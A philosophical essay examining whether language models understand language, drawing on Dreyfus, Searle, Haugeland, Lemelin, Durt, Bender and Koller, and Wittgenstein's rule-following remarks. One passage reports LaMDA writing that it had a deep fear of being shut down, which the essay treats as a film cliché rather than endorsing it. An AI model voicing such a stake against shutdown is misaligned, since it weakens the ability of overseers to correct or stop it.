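Dreyfus could say that she has lost the background, because there is no workshop for her to cope with. In *What Computers Can't Do* he distinguishes a situation from a physical state, and the vat shows why someone might do so. Her brain could be in exactly the same state in the vat as in the workshop, but only in the workshop is a real board about to split. Suppose that the surgeons put the brain back overnight, and in the morning she picks up a plane and works as well as ever. If she had lost the background, she has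 regained it without learning anything. It seems better to say that in the vat she lacked the opportunity to use her skill, as does a pianist in a prison cell, who we do not think has to come to understand music again when she is released.

Alternatively, Dreyfus could say that she does have a setting. The simulated board resists, the simulated chisel slips, and she adjusts her grip. This fits his descriptions of skill, because the situation would draw out her actions just as before. But then coping requires only something that responds in the right way, and a computer can provide that without any other people, since the neighbour who wants the door is simulated too. She would have a background, and understand her trade, without currently taking part in any shared practice.

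Dreyfus cannot choose between these answers by appealing to the experience of skilled action, because the carpenter's experience is the same in and out of the vat. He would need some other reason to think that real timber makes a difference.

The vat example poses a harder problem for Searle when we ask what her capacities are for. If the surgeons connected the same nerves to the controls of a ship, the pattern of signals that used to push a plane along a board would turn a rudder, so the neurons alone do not make it a capacity for planing. Searle describes the Background partly as abilities to engage in certain practices, which refers to things outside the skull. He could answer that her brain's history determines what the pattern is for, or that her conscious thoughts do. If the history does, her background depends partly on something beyond her present brain, though this need not be a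 community.

The test therefore supports Searle's view that the background is in a person's brain once she has acquired it, but it does not show what makes it a background for carpentry.

### Haugeland's four holisms

Haugeland asked what a machine would need in order to understand ordinary language. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he distinguished four kinds of holism. In each, a reader can make sense of a part only by drawing on a larger whole.

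**Holism of intentional interpretation.** Suppose an unfamiliar machine prints "Queen takes knight". Nobody can tell from this output alone whether it is a chess move, because that depends on whether the machine's other outputs also make sense as moves in the same game. *Haugeland's understanding* explains that Haugeland thought an observer needs a consistent way to pick out the machine's inputs and outputs and a reliable manual for translating them into moves. A sceptic can then play against the machine. Haugeland regarded this as a minimal kind of holism and introduced it mainly to distinguish the other kinds from it.

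**Common-sense holism.** His example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar allows "it" to refer to the bathtub. A reader rules this out because she knows that wet coats drip and that a bathtub is a good place for something that drips. She ignores the colour of the coat, which might have mattered in another sentence. Any piece of everyday knowledge may be relevant, and the reader has to find the right piece for each new sentence.

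**Situation holism.** Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes on the essay, reproduces Haugeland's story of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and then comes free, and Khoja falls on his back and sees the moon "finally back where it belonged". Someone who reads only this phrase will take it as a remark about the moon. The reader needs the whole situation, including the unmentioned fact that the moon in the well was a reflection, to see that the phrase reports Khoja's mistake and that the story is funny.

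**Existential holism.** A friend of Haugeland's had a white rat that followed her around. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and took it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the moment was. He thought embarrassment makes sense only to someone whose sense of self can be compromised by such moments.

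Haugeland's other examples of existential holism involve guilt and loss. In a fable from Aesop, a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off its tail. When the farmer later proposes peace, the snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son, nor the snake its tail. A reader who saw only two injuries and a rejected settlement would miss the point. Haugeland concluded that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

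### From caring to understanding

His argument has six steps.

1. Ordinary conversations and stories often turn on such things as embarrassment, guilt and pride.
2. Nobody fully understands them without understanding these things.
3. Only a being with a sense of itself as something that can be damaged or enhanced understands these things.
4. Only a being that cares who it is has such a sense of itself.
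5. Computers do not care who they are.
6. So computers do not fully understand ordinary conversations and stories.

The first step is true, but it limits the conclusion. Haugeland made exceptions for a few restricted fields, such as playing chess, analysing mass spectra and booking flights. Elsewhere in the essay he claims more boldly that existential holism is essential to understanding any text that has meaning in the familiar sense. The examples don't support this. A reader can follow instructions for bleeding a radiator without thinking about guilt, and much of what people ask language models about is more like those instructions than like Aesop's fables.

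The argument depends mostly on its third step. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), a reply to a later version of the argument, rejects that step on two grounds. First, Haugeland has not shown that a system must reproduce the processes behind this kind of personal involvement to understand. Second, even if it must, it could simulate those processes without being personally involved, much as a computer can simulate a storm without getting wet.

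Defenders can answer that there is more than one way to understand shame. The Lancaster University notes say that only a being with a sense of self can understand guilt and shame "in the way that counts". If that phrase refers to knowing what shame feels like, the third step is very plausible, but it is doubtful that a reader always needs this knowledge to understand a story, and the translator certainly doesn't need it to choose a German adjective. She needs to know that people are usually embarrassed to undress in front of strangers. If the phrase refers to that sort of knowledge, the third step needs an argument that Haugeland doesn't give.

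Haugeland used his examples partly to predict what machines would fail to do, and those predictions now look wrong. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Joseph Lemelin accepts that language models now satisfy the conditions for the first three holisms. When he asked ChatGPT about the raincoat, it correctly explained why the coat was wet and not the bathtub. In 2023, researchers who had long used the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built on ambiguous pronouns of this kind, conceded that language models had defeated it. Lemelin sees no sign of a principled limit on what the models may produce, so they can presumably also produce the right word for "sheepish". If understanding requires caring, a model's lack of caring may not show in its output.

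### Adding care or being changed by it

Lemelin defends the need for caring by rejecting an *additive* view of human understanding, which he finds on both sides of the debate. On this view, human understanding is what a capable machine could have, plus more of the same or one further ingredient. Engineers hold it when they expect understanding to come from larger networks or extra modules, and so do critics who think that the machines' existing abilities are adequate but that they lack a sense of self. On the alternative, *transformative* view, caring changes all of a person's abilities, so that even her grasp of a pronoun differs in kind from a machine's. Lemelin adapts the distinction from Matthew Boyle, who holds that reason changes human perception itself rather than adding a layer to what other animals have.

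On this basis, Lemelin denies that human reading and machine reading are two versions of one ability, even when they lead to the same answer. This is his reply to the familiar suggestion that machines may understand in their own way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

Lemelin uses Heidegger's account of time to explain how caring changes the rest. The rules of a game give a player a fixed present in which to move, common sense comes from a past she has inherited, and a reader sizing up a situation looks ahead to what may happen. Lemelin thinks these three belong together in a human life because a person is always concerned with what will become of her, and that Haugeland misleadingly presented them as separate hurdles for a machine. The mapping is loose, because chess also has a past and a future. Whether a move is legal depends on the moves before it, and a good player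 spends most of her time thinking ahead.

Lemelin's best example is a biologist studying cell division. She has to attend to what the cells do and to what her discipline counts as possible. This matters to her because her work is part of who she is. If an experiment fails to replicate, she has to ask why, and if the framework of her field stops working, she may have to give it up, along with the professional life she has built on it. Lemelin calls this taking responsibility, following Haugeland's later essays on Heidegger, and he thinks a being that could not take responsibility would have no world of things to understand. He adds that, on Haugeland's reading, Heidegger's "death" is the collapse of such a way of life rather than the death of the body.

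The example of the biologist shows that caring can affect much of how someone works. A colleague who cared less would notice less, check less and be slower to abandon a bad theory. But this makes caring a cause of better understanding, while Lemelin needs it to be necessary for any understanding at all. His requirement is also demanding. A five-year-old can follow the story about the rat and laugh at it, but it is hard to believe that she could question her entire framework of norms.

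The comparison with Boyle raises another difficulty. Boyle thinks that human and animal perception realise a common generic structure in different ways, so on his view dogs do perceive. If the parallel holds, Lemelin should conclude that machines have a different kind of understanding from ours. But he concludes that language models have none, because without care there is nothing for them to understand. This conclusion depends on the further claim that care makes things available to a thinker in the first place, which Lemelin takes largely from Heidegger, who was writing about human existence.

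### The indifferent translator

The courtroom interpreter who has no stake in the verdict is not a counterexample to Haugeland's view, because he requires only that a reader care who she is. A harder case is a translator who takes no pride even in her work. She is finishing a translation of a memoir that contains the story of the rat, and the job bores her. She has already handed in her notice, the client has paid, and nobody will check the work. Out of habit, she still chooses the word for "bashful" without hesitation, and she could explain why if asked.

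Haugeland could say that a person knows what "sheepishly" means from the rest of her life, in which she would hate to undress in front of a crowd.

Then suppose that an illness leaves her indifferent to everything, including her own dignity. She can still translate a page put in front of her, choosing the right words and giving the right reasons for them. On an additive view, the illness has removed the one ingredient that turned her skill into understanding, so she stopped understanding German when she fell ill. That is very hard to accept. Lemelin's view does better, because he can say that she acquired her skill as someone who cared, and that the skill is still shaped by that caring. But then she only needs to have cared in the past, which makes the requirement one about history, like the requirement that the AI therapist must have met its patient.

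Lemelin might instead say that she still has a capacity to care, which the illness has blocked. We could then suppose that the damage is permanent. If he replies that she no longer understands the page, he has to explain what she gets wrong about it. She may have lost something worth having, because what she reads no longer moves her, but being unmoved by an embarrassing story is different from not understanding it.

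### Whether caring is an internal state

Even if caring were necessary, it might be another internal state. After the surgery, the carpenter in the vat still cares as much about doing a good job, and she would be ashamed of a door that stuck. If caring is what separates people from machines, then the difference seems to be internal, and Haugeland's view becomes an internal-state criterion, though an unusual one because it includes caring.

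Lemelin would resist this. He describes care as a way of being that belongs to a life among moods, projects and other people, not as a faculty that could be detached from that life. But we cannot tell from this description whether the carpenter in the vat has lost care. If she still has it, care does not depend on real neighbours or real doors. If she has lost it, we need to know what is missing, since she feels and intends everything she did before.

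Perhaps she cares but no longer has anything at stake in her work. Writers often treat caring and having something at stake as the same thing, but in the vat she can have one without the other. No door can stick and no neighbour can complain, so her reputation is safe however badly she planes. Her life does depend on the surgeons' electricity supply, but she doesn't worry about it because she doesn't know about it. Having something at stake depends partly on a being's relation to the world, so a view that required it would not be purely internal. But Haugeland's examples rely on caring. The woman with the rat blushed because she minded what the passers-by thought, and she would have blushed just the same if they had been actors whose opinion could do her no harm.

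Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) develops the internal reading. It accepts Haugeland's criterion and agrees that computers do not yet meet it, but holds that people might one day make them give a damn. Evolution produced creatures that care without anyone designing them, and developers could go on selecting the systems that respond best to our needs, as breeders select dogs. Haugeland left this possibility open when he wrote that machines "at present" lack any personality. The weakness of the proposal is that selecting systems by how they respond selects for behaviour, and a system that merely acted as if it cared would pass just as well. A driverless car chosen because it brakes for pedestrians does what a caring driver would do, whether or not it cares. To tell the difference, developers would have to look inside the system and know what to look for.

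The appeal to responsibility could keep the view from becoming internal. Lemelin notes that the norms of a field such as biology are shared and have a history, so someone who takes responsibility as a biologist does so under standards she did not invent. If taking responsibility also means answering to the other people who hold those standards, then the carpenter in the vat no longer takes it, because the neighbours she thinks she answers to do not exist. The view would then be based on practice, like that of Robert Brandom, who holds that speakers keep track of one another's commitments. But this would also shift the emphasis from whether a speaker cares to whether others can hold her responsible for what she says. Haugeland's own statement suggests the opposite emphasis, because he located existential holism "in the reader", and a reader can care who she is even if there is no one else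 to answer to.

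## Whether training on text gives a model the background

For most of Dreyfus's career no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. He thought this was because machines lacked the background and nobody could program it into them as facts and rules. Language models now answer everyday requests in fluent prose, and they learned to do so mainly from text. Either text can give a machine the background, or these tasks need less of it than Dreyfus supposed.

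### Dreyfus's inference from failure

After a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, Dreyfus wrote his first long attack on artificial intelligence, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He reviewed work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in most of these areas researchers had an early success, made bold predictions and then got stuck. By 1954 Anthony Oettinger had built a mechanical dictionary that translated word by word. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, and Oettinger came to think the prospects for good automatic translation were grim. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the program that Simon and two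 colleagues had written.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, read Dreyfus's argument as a four-step diagnosis, an inference from a pattern of success and failure to its best explanation.

1. In one field after another, programs did well on simple tasks and then stopped improving.
2. A program can do the simple tasks by working through explicit alternatives, but the harder ones require a sense of what is relevant.
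3. People have this sense without working through alternatives.
4. The best explanation of the stalls is that programs lack whatever gives people this sense, and more programming of the same kind will not supply it.

Dreyfus supported the third step with a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, then went through possible moves one by one. Simon assumed the player had found the rook by an unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why the player would switch to slow conscious counting if this search was so fast and accurate, instead of letting it run until it produced the best move.

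In everyday life the problem is worse, because nobody can list everything that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus therefore classed everyday activities, including the use of natural language, as "totally intractable" for digital computers.

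He admitted that he had no proof and that nobody could say in advance how closely clever programming might approximate human performance. But he thought the record of failure amounted to a crucial experiment against the view that all thinking consists of discrete, determinate operations.

Neural networks were a harder case for Dreyfus, since they learn from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart welcomed them as possible evidence that Heidegger was right and that people act intelligently without a theory of the world. But the brothers also foresaw a problem with generalisation. A network has to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, and any two cases resemble each other in some respect. If the designer decides in advance which resemblances count, the network only displays the designer's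 intelligence. They argued that a network could find the right resemblances for itself only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions, and had a body like ours that can be injured.

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, still saw relevance as the central difficulty. Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had once expected a few million facts about objects to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus replied that the real problem was getting a machine to pick out the facts that mattered in a given situation, not storing them. By then some researchers had tried to build machines on Heideggerian lines, and he argued that their work had failed because it was not Heideggerian enough.

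The strength of an inference to the best explanation depends on which explanations it considers. One rival explanation was that the early programs had too little to learn from. Neither Dreyfus nor anyone else could test this in 1965.

### The method missing from his list

Martin and Williams find that Dreyfus did not say computers would never play good chess, though his critics often claimed he had and were delighted when he lost to a program called MacHACK in 1967. He wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess. But he also listed chess among the "uncomputable games", meaning that no machine could work it out in practice.

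1. If chess is computable in practice, then either a machine can trace every possible line of play or there is a shortcut.
2. No machine can trace every line of play.
3. There is no shortcut.
4. So chess is not computable in practice.

The second premise is well supported. In a 1950 paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, and that a computer running at one megahertz would need 10⁹⁰ years to go through them.

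The game of nim gives an example of a shortcut. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from any one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program can win without looking ahead. It writes the number of matches in each row in binary and combines the numbers digit by digit, putting 1 where an odd number of rows have a 1, and 0 elsewhere. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches are 011, 100 and 101, which combine to 010. A player who always leaves her opponent with 000 is certain to win, so here she should take two matches from the row of three. A computer called Nimrod played this way at the Festival of Britain in 1951.

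Nobody has found such a formula for chess. Dreyfus also considered rules of thumb for choosing which moves a program should examine, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. These rules have exceptions, and he thought experts know when to break them without being able to say how they know.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched a vast number of positions, but it also had a store of 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position on the board matched one in the store, Deep Blue took account of which moves players had made there, how often, how strong those players were and how their games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves that did well by these measures, and sometimes played one without searching. Martin and Williams point out that Dreyfus's list did not include this method. The grandmasters did not have to explain their skill, because Deep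 Blue had a record of their moves.

Martin and Williams do not show how much the stored games contributed to the victory, and the search may have been enough without them. Their criticism holds either way, because it concerns what Dreyfus left out. A machine that follows rules might still be able to use experts' know-how even if the experts cannot put it into rules. Dreyfus had suggested in 1965 that a person who spotted the promising areas of the board and a machine that counted out the moves would make a formidable team, and with Deep Blue the people had done their part years earlier.

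Martin and Williams overstate the likeness when they add that it would not be far wrong to call the stored games an early large language model. The store was useful only while the position on the board was one somebody had reached before, whereas a language model has to respond to sentences nobody has written before. Dreyfus and his brother's worry about generalisation therefore applies to language models in a way it didn't to Deep Blue's store.

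### Text as a record of practice

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, applies the point about chess to language models. An older OpenAI model can sometimes play well when given the opening moves of a game in standard notation. Wallis thinks it is completing the record of a performance, without reasoning about pieces on a board. Its moves alone cannot confirm this, because a model that kept track of the pieces might make the same moves.

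He also suggests that ordinary text records practices, and one of his examples is about tools. Researchers working with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky showed a peasant a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which of them one word could cover. They expected him to leave out the log, but the peasant insisted that it belonged with the others, since the tools would build nothing without wood. He was grouping things by the work they belonged to, much as Heidegger says we do. People who write about hammers usually have work in mind too, so "hammer" tends to occur near "nail" and "board", and a network that learns these patterns picks up some trace of that work.

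Text also preserves people's judgments about what is relevant. Wallis notes that Wikipedia's descriptions of birds of prey nearly always mention their colouring, which helps readers identify them, while descriptions of attack helicopters never do. The writers applied the rule that colour matters for birds without having to write it down. Their judgments, spread over thousands of articles, are the kind of knowledge that Dreyfus thought programmers could never list.

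However, text is far from a complete record of what people do. A recipe leaves out most of the cooking, unlike the written score of a chess game, which contains everything that matters to the game. The background is especially likely to be missing because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. Restaurants don't write on their menus, for example, that steaks are served without concrete. But unstated assumptions still affect what people write. In thousands of stories and reviews, diners cut their steaks and complain that the meat is tough, which would hardly make sense if steaks came in concrete. A network could therefore learn to continue such stories correctly even if the assumption never appears in its training text.

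### Patterns, context and co-text

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, agree that written text reflects how people use language, though only in part and with distortions. They think this explains why the models' output makes sense to us. People constantly reuse phrases, associations and ways of telling a story, which structure how they think and feel as well as what they say. A model extracts these patterns and recombines them, like someone making a collage. On this view, we don't need to suppose that the model understands anything.

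When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was given a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, it wrote that it had felt more anxious than usual and had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Another model, Google's LaMDA, wrote that it had a deep fear of being shut down, a cliché about computers from films and novels. These cases are good evidence that a machine can describe an experience convincingly without having had it, but weaker evidence about understanding in general. GPT-3's answer was false because it had not lived through a pandemic, but a model can correctly explain why a raincoat was left in the bathtub without making any false claim about itself.

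Durt and colleagues' account mainly explains where the ability comes from, though they present it as a better explanation than understanding. A child also learns to speak by picking up patterns from the people around her, and we don't conclude from this that she doesn't understand what she says. To rule out understanding, they would have to show that a system can use the patterns this well without forming the internal states that an internal-state theorist would count as understanding. That depends on what happens inside the models, which their paper does not examine.

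In a later paper, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt gives a more direct reason for denying that models understand. He distinguishes *co-text*, the text surrounding a word, from *context*, which includes co-text but also the situation, the speaker's purposes, shared customs and the rest of the world in which people live. He holds that a language model has only co-text, and that text has meaning only in context. But he also holds that computations on co-text can make up for the missing context remarkably well.

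Suppose a man types, "My father's funeral is on Thursday and my only dark suit doesn't fit any more. What should I do?" A current assistant will probably offer condolences and suggest urgent alterations, hiring or borrowing a suit, or wearing a dark jacket with other trousers. It will not suggest losing weight or postponing the funeral. The network receives the request only as a series of tokens. But it has learned from a huge number of texts how people write about funerals, tight clothes and short deadlines, and these patterns are enough for it to select the few suggestions that matter.

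The man reads the reply in a context that the model lacks. The word "relative" makes him think of his brother, who wears the same size, but he remembers that they haven't spoken since they quarrelled about their father's care. He knows that the nearest tailor closes on Wednesdays. He may also realise that a borrowed suit would upset his aunts more than a tight one. If he typed all this in, it would become co-text, and the model would probably take account of it.

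The example supports Durt's claim that users supply much of the context, but it doesn't show that the model fails to understand the request. A volunteer on a telephone helpline would understand it without knowing anything about the brother or the aunts either. If her understanding differs from the model's, it must be because she has lived among people, has probably been to funerals and knows what it is to wear clothes. Durt would agree. He argues that even a baby understands some of what goes on around her before she learns any words, and that a child can learn "cat" from a single example because cats already have a place in her world.

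Durt also claims that sensors and motors would not help, because for the model their signals would only be more co-text. But the same argument would apply to the carpenter's brain, which receives only nerve signals and relates them to other nerve signals. If a camera can give a model only co-text, it is unclear why eyes give a brain anything more. Durt could say that the person, not her brain, sees the board, and that she sees it as part of a life in which boards matter. But someone might then say that a robot, not the network that controls it, sees the board, and the dispute would be about what kind of life is required.

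### The octopus on the cable

A well-known thought experiment supports a similar conclusion without mentioning practices. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult he has invented, the octopus replies convincingly with the sort of praise that followed earlier inventions. Then a bear attacks him, and he asks how to defend himself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks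 are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that the octopus cannot learn this relation because it has access only to the expressions. They conclude, in words that Durt and colleagues quote, that "a system exposed only to form in its training cannot in principle learn meaning".

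One reply to Bender and Koller is that the octopus fails to help the islander facing a bear because the two islanders' chatter contains very little about bears. If it had read every hunting manual and survival guide in print, it could tell him to make himself look large, back away slowly and hold the sticks ready, and today's language models readily give this kind of advice. Bender and Koller chose the emergency to show where imitation breaks down, but it doesn't break down there for a system with enough text, so the story no longer provides a test of understanding.

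Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that the connections between words are enough to give them some meaning. In an example of his that Durt discusses, someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, learns that it is like an oboe and so knows something about what the word means. Manning thinks language models learn meanings this way too. Durt answers that the explanation helps only because the person already knows what an oboe is. Someone who knows no Chinese would learn little from a Chinese dictionary, even if she memorised how all its characters relate to one another.

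Durt is right that the human learner starts with an advantage. But a large body of text has more structure than the dictionary example suggests. A small set of relations could fit many subjects, while the relations among millions of words about cooking, weather, illness and money might fit very little except the world that people wrote about. Manning could therefore say that a word gets some of its meaning from its place in the whole pattern. Durt and colleagues accept a weaker claim, that a word's distribution reflects only part of its meaning.

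The octopus is also a strange stand-in for a language model. It gets hungry, avoids predators and, in the story, cuts the cable because it is lonely, so a follower of Dreyfus should say that it has a world, though not the islanders' world. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, since it has been trained on a vast amount of human writing but has never lived anywhere. Bender and Koller's argument treats the two alike because it requires only that a system have contact with the things words refer to. An octopus that watched the islands through a periscope might learn what "coconut" refers to and still not take part in the islanders' practices.

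Their conclusion follows almost directly from their definition of meaning. Someone who accepts the definition can hold that a model trained only on text understands nothing, however well it answers, but the octopus example won't persuade someone who rejects it. The argument also doesn't cover assistants that developers have trained on people's ratings, since a rating gives some information about whether an answer did what the person wanted.

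### How models do on everyday tasks

In 2024, Schuering and Schmid's *What Can Computers Do Now?* concluded that artificial intelligence had come closer to disproving Dreyfus on common sense but had not settled the matter. Their evidence is weak because it comes mostly from voice assistants that report the traffic or find flights, and a programmer can anticipate such requests. A year later, Durt wrote that language models "appear to handle relevance fine", although he denies that anything is relevant to the models themselves. Lemelin's exchange with ChatGPT about the wet raincoat also suggests that language models can handle relevance.

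Martin and Williams, who have regularly tested ChatGPT since its release in November 2022, are less impressed and report that it is not strong at deductive logic. Models have since become much better at proofs, but Dreyfus's theory predicted the reverse of this early weakness. In 1965 he thought digital computers would do best with logic, where everything is explicit, and worst with ordinary language. The first widely used language models were more reliable at writing a tactful letter than at checking a syllogism.

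All this evidence consists of examples and impressions, such as the notorious advice to put glue on pizza, which Wallis recalls. It is a poor guide to how often a model overlooks something important. A measured comparison, such as the diagnostic trial in which GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians, would be better evidence. But whoever writes up a medical case has already decided which findings to include, just as the man with the tight suit mentioned the funeral and left out the colour of his front door. In both cases a person has done part of the work that Dreyfus thought machines could not do. Agents, models that open files and web pages and choose what to read next, are a better test because they get less of this help.

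Even so, the examples are enough to refute Dreyfus's 1965 claim that everyday language is totally intractable for digital computers, since every current language model runs on them. This holds even if a neural network is not the kind of program he had in mind. He quoted Shannon's hunch that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine whose natural operation is "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of a neural network, but Dreyfus mistakenly inferred that such a machine could not be a digital computer.

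His prediction has held up better outside language. A model can give good advice about hanging a door without having hung one, and its advice doesn't show that it could feel when the hinge was about to bind.

### What supports the claim about understanding

Dreyfus's prediction about what machines would fail to do is separate from his claim that understanding requires the background. The failures supported the claim because a missing background seemed to explain them best. Where machines no longer fail, the claim loses that support.

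Durt and colleagues quote Dreyfus as saying that intelligence requires understanding, and that understanding requires giving a computer "the background of common sense". If a model's reply about the funeral shows intelligence, then by Dreyfus's own reasoning the model has the background, and it got it from text. To avoid this conclusion, one must deny either that the reply shows intelligence or that intelligence requires the background. Denying that the reply shows intelligence is hard to defend without changing the standard each time a machine meets it. Denying that intelligence requires the background means giving up the link between behaviour and understanding, which was needed to infer from machines' failures that they lacked understanding. Durt and colleagues give up this link, and say that a machine's passing some version of the Turing test would explain nothing.

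Language models need enormous amounts of text to learn, whereas the child Durt describes learns "cat" from one example. This suggests that she starts with something the network lacks when its training begins. But the difference is in how the ability is acquired, and it doesn't show that the trained model understands less. A slow student who needs a thousand exercises to grasp long division may end up understanding it as well as a quick one.

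Dreyfus's descriptions of human skill don't fill the gap either. Martin and Williams note that he constantly mixed claims about computers with claims about people. An expert may see the right move without following rules, but that tells us how people understand. To apply it to machines, we would need a further reason to think there is no other way to understand, and the machines' failures used to provide one.

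Whether training on text gives a model the background largely depends on what the background is supposed to do. In Dreyfus's arguments against artificial intelligence, it mainly let people see what is relevant without checking everything. Training on text gives a model a good deal of this ability, at least for tasks that people can put into words. But if having the background means living among others, with a body and purposes of one's own, then no amount of training on text about such a life provides it. A defender of the practice-based criterion can keep this second conception, but she can no longer argue for it by pointing to what machines get wrong in conversation.

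## Following rules and being held to account

If machines' mistakes no longer support the practice-based criterion, its defenders need an argument that applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. Many of them look for one in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. If using a word correctly means following a rule, and only a shared practice can settle what the rule requires, then a system outside the practice might produce all the right words and still not understand them.

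### The pupil who writes 1004

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write series of numbers. The pupil first copies the numerals from 0 to 9 while the teacher guides his hand, then has to continue alone. He may write them in a random order or make a systematic mistake, such as swapping each pair to get 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. Eventually he goes on as we do, and the teacher says he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein points out that nobody can state exactly how far the pupil must get before the teacher has a right to say this.

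Next the teacher gives the order "+2" and tests the pupil on numbers up to 1000. Beyond 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples won't help, because they all agree with what he has done. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes the order as we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. Similarly, someone might naturally respond to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

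The teacher probably never thought about the step from 1000 to 1002, and he certainly didn't think about every later step, so we can't easily explain the pupil's mistake by saying that he missed what the teacher had in mind. The teacher can still truthfully say that he knew all along what should come after 1000, but Wittgenstein takes this to mean only that he would have said "1002" if asked.

Having a formula in mind can't be what separates the teacher from the pupil, since a formula could occur to someone who didn't understand it. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and another, who is watching, suddenly says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that the series was easy. His understanding can't consist in any of these. Understanding a word can't consist in having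 a mental picture either, since a person who pictures a cube on hearing "cube" might still use the word for a triangular prism, following some odd method of projection on which the picture fits.

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Whatever comes before the pupil's mind when he grasps a rule, there is more than one way to apply it.
2. If he also has in mind an instruction for applying it, there is more than one way to apply the instruction.
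3. So nothing that comes before his mind settles by itself what counts as going on correctly.
4. There is nevertheless a difference between going on correctly and going wrong.
5. So the difference depends on something else, namely how people learn to use the rule and how they regularly use it.

Dreyfus's regress argument had a similar form, and one reply was that a regress of rules can end in a physical mechanism, as in a pocket calculator. But suppose a worn contact makes the calculator show 1004 when someone adds 2 to 1000. The mechanism, worn contact included, fully explains the 1004. If we say the calculator has gone wrong, we are comparing it with something other than its actual mechanism. Wittgenstein makes much the same point about machines in general. He says that when people talk as if all of a machine's movements were already in it, they are thinking of an ideal machine and forgetting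 that real parts bend, break and melt.

The first three steps make a convincing case against the view that understanding is a conscious episode. They are less of a problem for defenders of the internal-state criterion, who can say that understanding is a lasting state the pupil is unaware of. Wittgenstein's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of evidence.

### Criteria and symptoms

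In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein explains the distinction with an example from medicine. Suppose doctors define angina, here a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus is then a *criterion* of angina, because it is part of what doctors mean by the word. An inflamed throat is a *symptom*, because they have learned from experience that it tends to go with the bacillus.

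In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein treats the pupil's application of the rule as a criterion of understanding, and the feeling that a series is easy as at most a symptom. A symptom indicates understanding. Even a criterion does not quite constitute it, since someone can satisfy the criterion in unusual circumstances without understanding. Wittgenstein imagines a man who learns a Russian sentence by heart and recites it while looking at the printed words. He seems to be reading until we find out that he memorized the sentence. In normal circumstances, though, anyone who sees a person read fluently from a new page needs no further evidence that the person can read.

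Defenders of the internal-state criterion will say that something in the brain must distinguish the man who reads from the man who recites. Wittgenstein replies that such mechanisms "are only hypotheses, models designed to explain" what we observe. He thinks we can treat knowledge as a state of an apparatus only if we know how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. In the 1940s, nobody knew this about a pupil's brain. But he allows that if a machine turned written marks into sounds, as a pianola does with its paper roll, we could reasonably say that it read its first word only after someone had wired certain parts together.

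This part of Wittgenstein's case is weaker for language models than for people, because researchers can examine how a model works. But he has another objection. Even if he found something that happened whenever people understood, he asks, why should that be the understanding? Researchers who look for understanding inside a model must first find cases in which it seems to understand, which they identify by how it applies what it has learned.

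This shows that people start from application when they decide what to look for, but not that there is nothing more to find. Doctors must have noticed sore throats long before they could look for a bacillus, but they were right to redefine the disease when they found one. A defender of the internal-state criterion can propose redefining understanding in the same way.

### Kripke's sceptic and the community

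Wittgenstein's argument ends by appealing to training and regular use, but it is unclear whether one person's regular use would be enough for following a rule. The best-known interpretation, from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), requires a community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke set out the argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

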